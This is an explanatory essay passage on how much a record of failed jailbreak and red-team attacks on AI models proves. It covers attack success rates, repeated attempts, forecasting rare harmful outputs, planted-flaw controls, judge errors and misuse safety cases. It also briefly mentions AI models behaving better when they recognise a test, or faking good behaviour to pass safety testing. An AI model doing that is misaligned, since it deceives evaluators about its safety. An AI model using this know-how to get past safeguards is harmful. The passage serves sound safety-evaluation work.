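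Claude Fable 5 had already been broken once before FAR.AI tested it. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and within days the US government restricted access. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* attributes the restriction to a cybersecurity jailbreak, since addressed, and says the model returned worldwide on 1 July. FAR.AI tested it about two weeks later, so its result describes the repaired version. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), a FAR.AI newsletter, also reports critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of two earlier models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which FAR.AI helped the developers address.

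Other breaks may never become public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to companies. If some researchers keep quiet for that reason, someone may already have broken a model that has no published breaks.

### The chance per attempt

Gray Swan, an AI security company, reports how often a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives these rates for three models released in November 2026:

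| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A break here is much smaller than a universal jailbreak, so these figures do not contradict a test that found none. The figures are also easy to underestimate because attackers can try again. If attempts are independent and each has a 1.4 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success exceeds one half at the 50th attempt.

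But the average success rate alone does not determine how the chance of success grows with the number of attempts. An average of 1.4 per cent could also mean that 1.4 per cent of the attacks always work and the rest never do. Repeating a randomly chosen attack 50 times would then succeed 1.4 per cent of the time, instead of 51 per cent. Real models probably fall somewhere in between, as those studied by Schaeffer and colleagues did. To find out what persistent attackers can achieve, a developer has to measure success at several numbers of attempts, with attackers who can adapt.

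Attack success rates in Gray Swan's public contests vary widely between models. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company relaunched the contests in October with $300,000 in prize money. In a round that ran from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8 per cent per message. The rate ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

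Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, broke anything. If every message had the same 2.8 per cent chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have only a 6 per cent chance of never succeeding, and the average participant sent more than 1,200. So either most people gave up after a handful of messages or the successes came mainly from a skilled minority, and probably both. The successful quarter averaged 133 breaks each, many of which presumably reused the same idea.

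Even at the hardest model's rate of 0.3 per cent, an attacker would have a 50 per cent chance of a break within about 230 messages if attempts were independent. Under the same assumption, a tester who sent that model the 520 prompts of AdvBench would see no success about 21 per cent of the time.

### Forecasting from near misses

A count of failed attacks does not show how close any of them came to succeeding. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to measure this closeness in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that is usually refused might draw a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. They call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*.

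Their method forecasts the worst prompt in a large collection from a small sample:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in the sample. A tester can send the prompt many times, or calculate how likely the model is to produce a particular answer from the probabilities it gives to each word.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest values.
3. Fit a curve to them. The theory of extreme values suggests that, among the most dangerous prompts, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.
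4. Extend the curve to the number of prompts expected in use.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability p above 1 in 22,000, and one in 1,000 has a p above 1 in 1,100. From the first threshold to the second, −ln p falls from 10 to 7, or by 30 per cent. If it keeps falling by 30 per cent with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, it will be 4.9 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 3.4 for the worst in 100,000, or probabilities of 1 in 134 and 1 in 31. A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen only refusals.

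To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some must have missed by far more. A third of all the forecasts were too low, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts in the sample.

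Most of these tests predicted the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence, which takes less computation than predicting the chance of any harmful answer. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku measured how often the answers it generated contained a telltale keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. Such predictions are useful for deciding where to test further, but too uncertain to be the only reason for releasing a model.

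Sending every prompt thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the compute needed by steering the model towards harmful answers, so that they appear more often, and then correcting the estimate for the steering. This could make it practical to measure near misses for ordinary harmful answers as well as for single sentences.

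If a classifier blocks a prompt every time, resending the prompt does not show how close it came to getting through. The developer could check the classifier's score for the prompt, but outside testers usually cannot.

The forecasts also assume that later prompts come from the same source as the sample, and Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt. Within that limit, a developer can use the forecasts to anticipate when a thousand failures will soon be followed by a success. The automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers changed its prompts in response to earlier results, so a forecast based on ordinary failed prompts would probably not have predicted it.

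## What makes a record of failed attacks stronger evidence?

How much a failed campaign counts against weakness depends on two numbers. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign breaks a weak system, and q₀ the chance that it breaks a strong one. A failure multiplies the odds that the system is weak by the likelihood ratio

(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)

For the team in Kaur's example, with chances of 90 and 10 per cent, the ratio is one ninth. Kaur also expresses this as 3.17 bits of evidence, where each bit halves the odds. Another team in Kaur's comparison breaks 90 per cent of weak systems and 85 per cent of strong ones, so a failure by this team reduces the odds only to two thirds of what they were. Even five independent failures by this team provide only 2.92 bits, less than a single failure by the first team.

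Both teams have the same success rate against weak systems, so anyone who sees only that rate will think their failures are equally informative. The second team is better at finding flaws, because it breaks nearly every system it attacks. But when it fails, the system is almost as likely to be weak as strong.

A small error in q₁ can greatly change how much a failed attack lowers the odds. If the first team broke 99 per cent of weak systems instead of 90, its failure would divide the odds by 90 instead of nine. If it still broke 90 per cent of weak systems but never broke a strong one, its failure would divide them by ten. Testers therefore need a good estimate of how often a team misses a weakness.

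The number of failed campaigns needed depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the model is weak. Under Kaur's rule, the regulator should approve the model only once those odds are at most 1 to 100. Two independent failures by the first team lower the odds to 1 to 81, and a third lowers them to 1 to 729, so three are enough. The second team would have to fail 12 times.

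### Testing the testers

To measure q₁, testers need a *positive control*, a system known to be breakable that they attack in the same way as the real target. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their testers break them.

A few controls can't show that a team rarely misses weak systems. Suppose a team attacks ten weak systems and breaks them all. The zero-failure formula, applied to misses instead of successful attacks, gives an upper bound of 26 per cent on the team's miss rate for such systems. If a cautious owner assumes that rate, the team's next failure divides the odds that the owner's system is weak by only about four, even if the team never breaks a strong system. The team would have to break 59 controls without a miss to show that it misses fewer than 5 per cent, and 299 to show that it misses fewer than 1 per cent.

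An older version of a product can also serve as a control. If the production version of Anthropic's classifiers were broken at the same rate as bounty hunters broke the previous generation, its test would still have produced no universal jailbreak about a third of the time. Finding none therefore reduces the odds that the new version is as weak as the old one by a factor of about three at most, ignoring the changes in the rules.

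The team should not know which system is the control, because people search harder for a flaw they know is there. An AI model may also behave better than usual when it recognises a test, and Kaur warns that the detection rate measured on the reference model would then overstate what the team can detect in the real one.

The other number, q₀, is harder to measure because nobody can be sure that a system is strong. Kaur advises using an upper limit for q₀ when there is no good estimate, since this can only understate how informative a failure is.

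### Eighteen of twenty planted flaws

Another way to measure a team is to hide flaws in the real system. The method goes back to Mills, who in 1972 proposed that one member of a testing team should plant errors in a program for another member to find. It works like capture-recapture, with the planted flaws as the first team's catch:

real flaws ≈ planted flaws × real flaws found / planted flaws found

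Suppose the owner plants 20 flaws, and the testers find 18 of them and nine real ones. The estimated number of real flaws is 20 × 9/18 = 10, so one real flaw is probably left.

If the testers find 18 of the 20 planted flaws and no real ones, the estimate is zero real flaws, which sounds more certain than it should. If the program had one real flaw, exactly as easy to find as the planted ones, it would be equally likely to come anywhere in the order in which the testers would find all 21 flaws if they never stopped. They would miss it only if it were one of the last three, which has a probability of 3/21, or one in seven.

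*Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) gives a general formula, which in this case yields 18/21, or 86 per cent confidence that there are no real flaws. As with the zero-failure bound, this figure is the reliability of the method, not the probability that the program is clean. An owner who had thought the program equally likely to contain one such flaw or none should now put the chance of a flaw at one in eight. Three real flaws of this kind would all go undetected in only about one in 177 tests.

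If the testers had found four of the 20 planted flaws and no real ones, they would have missed a single real flaw 17 times out of 21. Without the planted flaws, they would have reported in both cases that they found no flaws.

### Why planted flaws are easier to find

This calculation assumes that the real flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues tested that assumption in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), using eight fuzzers, 20 programs and more than 80 years of computer time. The fuzzers found most of the planted bugs in many of the programs. But they found none of 50 real bugs that others had already reported in the same software, so Mills's formula would have given an estimate of zero real bugs.

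Most of the planted bugs lay close to the program's main path, the code that ordinary inputs reach, while the real ones were further away. Many planted bugs also had a simple trigger, a particular four-byte value in the input. The fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs on its own and 655 when the researchers gave it a list of constants taken from the program. The list raised the measured detection rate because it suited the way the planted bugs had been made, and it may not help find real ones.

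The experiment may exaggerate the difference. Bundt and colleagues ran the programs without the usual detectors for memory errors, because the planted bugs caused crashes anyway. The fuzzers may also have triggered real bugs that went unnoticed because they corrupted memory without crashing the program.

In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) argue that people tend to plant flaws that are easy to define. Most real errors are unintentional, and mistakes that people make without noticing are hard to imitate on purpose. In an earlier study, the two best checking programs had found 84 and 80 per cent of the errors planted in a spreadsheet. Aurigemma and Panko instead used 97 errors that students had made naturally. Five people each ran two checking programs on them, and the programs usefully flagged an error in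 only five of 970 chances. Human inspectors found 56 per cent of the errors, about the same share as in studies with planted errors.

The programs did so badly partly because 84 per cent of the errors were planning errors, in which a student misunderstood the problem and then entered the wrong formula correctly. That left nothing odd for a program to detect. The comparison is rough, because these were not the two programs that had done best in the earlier study and the researchers did not test the programs' mapping functions. But it suggests that tests with planted flaws can greatly overstate what an automated tool would find, even when they give a fair idea of what people would find.

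Owners can avoid some of this by giving testers an old version of the system with real flaws that have since been found and repaired. Bundt and colleagues point out that such flaws favour techniques like the ones that found them, so this method is biased too. Both methods leave out flaws that nobody has been able to find or imagine, so an owner should treat the measured q₁ as an upper limit for flaws in general.

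### When attack success rates are comparable

Since q₁ and q₀ are themselves attack success rates, a tester has to measure them in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and do so accurately.

Their example of a breach of the first condition is a paper that reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its own jailbreak and 31 per cent for a rival. The figure for its own method came from scoring the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the rival's came from a single response to each. A request that works once in 100 tries has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392, so the two figures are weak evidence of which method is better.

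Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any jailbreak. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one response was judged a success. In a large comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best method had reached 88 per cent on the same model, also counting the best of about 50 tries, though with a different judge. Much of the success credited to the jailbreak may therefore have come from repeated attempts.

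The second condition often fails because of the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. If a judge recognises a share s of real successes and wrongly counts a share f of failures, a system with a true success rate α will have a measured rate of

sα + f(1 − α)

Suppose two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50 per cent, and the judge classifies 80 per cent of the responses from each correctly. On the first system, it recognises 90 per cent of successes and wrongly counts 30 per cent of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60 per cent. On the second, it recognises 76 per cent of successes and wrongly counts 16 per cent of failures, so the measured rate is 46 per cent. The measured rates differ even though the true rates and the judge's accuracy are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately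 for each system and each method of attack.

When a record shows no successful attacks, any successes that the judge missed matter most. If the judge misses a third of successful attacks, 520 recorded failures put the success rate below 0.86 per cent, rather than below 0.57 per cent as they would if it missed none.

The requests can also be unsuitable. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set meant to test whether models follow their developers' rules on political activity, and judged that only one request in ten was clearly against OpenAI's rules to answer. A model that answered the others might look dangerous without having done anything forbidden.

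### What a report must state

Kaur proposes a template that a developer would complete for each kind of harm before using a clean result as evidence. It asks for exact counts, the unit of trial, the correlation between trials, q₁ with the control used to measure it, q₀ or a limit on it, and the strongest claim that the result supports. It has no entries for the testers' hours or pay, the rule for stopping, or changes to the system during the test. A reader who wants to weigh a clean record needs those too:

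| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Failures to steal data are no evidence about other goals, such as shutting the system down. |
| Access | Attackers may see code, scores or error messages that the testers did not. |
| Skill, with results on controls | Without them, nobody can tell a strong system from a weak team. |
| Time and money spent, per person | A total can hide how long each person kept at it. |
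| Unit of trial | It decides whether a bound applies to attempts or to whole campaigns. |
| Judge and its error rates | A judge that misses successes makes the system look stronger. |
| Stopping rule | Testers who choose when to stop can wait for a good run. |
| Changes to the system | Earlier failures may concern a different version. |

The last two rows are easy to underrate. Suppose a system breaks on 1 per cent of attempts. After each break, the developer applies a patch that does nothing and restarts the count, stopping only after 299 failed attacks in a row. That is normally enough to rule out a 1 per cent break rate at 95 per cent confidence. Reaching it takes about 1,900 attempts on average, including about 19 breaks. If the developer reports only the last 299 attempts, the record shows no breaks, even though the system still breaks on 1 per cent of attempts. A reader who saw the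 full record would notice the problem at once.

Published reports have fallen well short of this standard. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, most of them from 2023 and 2024, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the documents described how much the trials depended on one another.

### From red-team hours to a safety case

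A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides one broad claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that somebody can check. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant, without safeguards, could help an amateur cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that, with the safeguards, the assistant does not raise the expected harm above a fixed threshold.

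Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an amateur would need. Red-teamers then try to get answers, and the developer records how many each one gets for the time spent. The developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays bonuses for success, excludes anyone with shares in the company, and gives the team at least as much access as an amateur would have. Red-teamers who would have been banned keep their accounts, but the developer adds the estimated time needed to get round a ban to the time they spent.

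A model then converts that time into risk. Its central assumption is that safeguards delay an amateur without changing what he does. Suppose he would make one request a day and give up after 60 days. If he needs an extra day to evade safeguards for each answer, he gets only as far in 60 days as he would have in 30 without them. The expected harm is the chance of success times the number of people who try times the damage each success would do.

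For example, suppose 50 people try each year, each with 60 days, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of success without the assistant and a 10 per cent chance with an unguarded one. Suppose the safeguards leave each person only 30 days of unguarded use, which lowers the chance to 4 per cent. The expected number of successes is then 0.5 a year without the assistant, five with it unguarded and two with it guarded. The guarded assistant adds 1.5 successes a year, and the developer has to compare the damage from those with the threshold.

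Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The red team measures only the delay. Experts estimate the number of people who try, their patience, their chances of success and the damage, and they have few real cases to learn from. If the true number of people is 500 instead of 50, the risk is ten times as high, and red teaming would not reveal the mistake. The claim that the requests are representative also rests on expert judgement alone.

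With this method, if no tester gets an answer, the developer learns only that the delay is longer than the test, and has to guess how much longer.

The delay can also disappear as soon as somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. The case addresses this with continued testing after release and a promise to act within a month. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after such a jailbreak appeared, which would leave enough time. But the simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people try. This is probably the weakest assumption in the case, since a free and easy method would presumably attract people who had not thought the attempt worthwhile. Clymer and colleagues also leave open what to do about harms that need only a few requests, where a month would be far too slow.

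Another premise is that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Part of the case's support for this is that the language models of early 2025 did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would have to establish this again for each new model.

Even with these weaknesses, the format has an advantage over a bare count of failures because a critic can replace a particular assumption and recalculate the risk.

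### The worst prior that fits the facts

A safety case that uses probabilities also needs a prior, and *conservative Bayesian inference* limits how freely the owner can pick a convenient one. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, credit the idea to Bishop and others in 2011. The owner states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, such as 90 per cent confidence that the developers met their target. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

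Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, work out this worst prior for self-driving cars. Let ε be the target failure rate, θ the prior confidence that the car meets it, and p the higher rate that the owner wants to rule out. After a clean record, the worst prior has only two points:

1. It puts the whole share θ exactly at ε. A good car is then as bad as a good car can be, so the clean record favours it as little as possible.
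2. It puts the remaining share, 1 − θ, just above p. A bad car is then only slightly too bad, so it has the best possible chance of a clean record.

After n miles without a fatal accident, the odds that the car's rate is no higher than p are at least

θ/(1 − θ) × [(1 − ε)/(1 − p)]ⁿ

The second factor is the likelihood ratio of a failed campaign turned upside down, with n miles of driving as the campaign.

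Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a company aims to make its cars 100 times safer than that, and wants 95 per cent confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. It needs 69 million miles without a fatal accident if it can justify 90 per cent confidence before testing that the cars meet the target, and 476 million if it can justify only 10 per cent. The ordinary zero-failure bound, which uses no prior, requires 275 million.

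The same formula applies to independent attacks from a fixed source. An owner might want 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one attempt in 100 succeeds, for a system with a target success rate of one in 10,000. An owner who is already 90 per cent confident that the system meets its target needs to see 76 failed attempts, while one who is only 10 per cent confident needs 517. The ordinary bound requires 299.

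No clean record, however long, can support a claim stricter than the target, because the owner gave no reason to think the rate might be lower than ε and the worst-case prior therefore assigns no probability to lower rates. The method also does not supply the initial 90 per cent confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety mechanism that engineers can verify separately, but they consider justifying enough prior confidence for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars to be an unsolved problem. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the approach to the worst-case chance that software will keep running without failure, which is closer to what an owner wants to know.

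Salako and Zhao drop the assumption that trials are independent. They find that if an assessor starts with too little confidence, a growing clean record can eventually lower that confidence. In some cases, a record with a few software failures justifies more confidence than one with none. This is probably because a very long clean run could occur either because the system is reliable or because the tests all repeat one another. A few scattered failures make the second explanation less likely, because they show that the tests can detect a fault. In a security test, where those failures would be successful attacks, testers can get the same reassurance more safely from a positive control.
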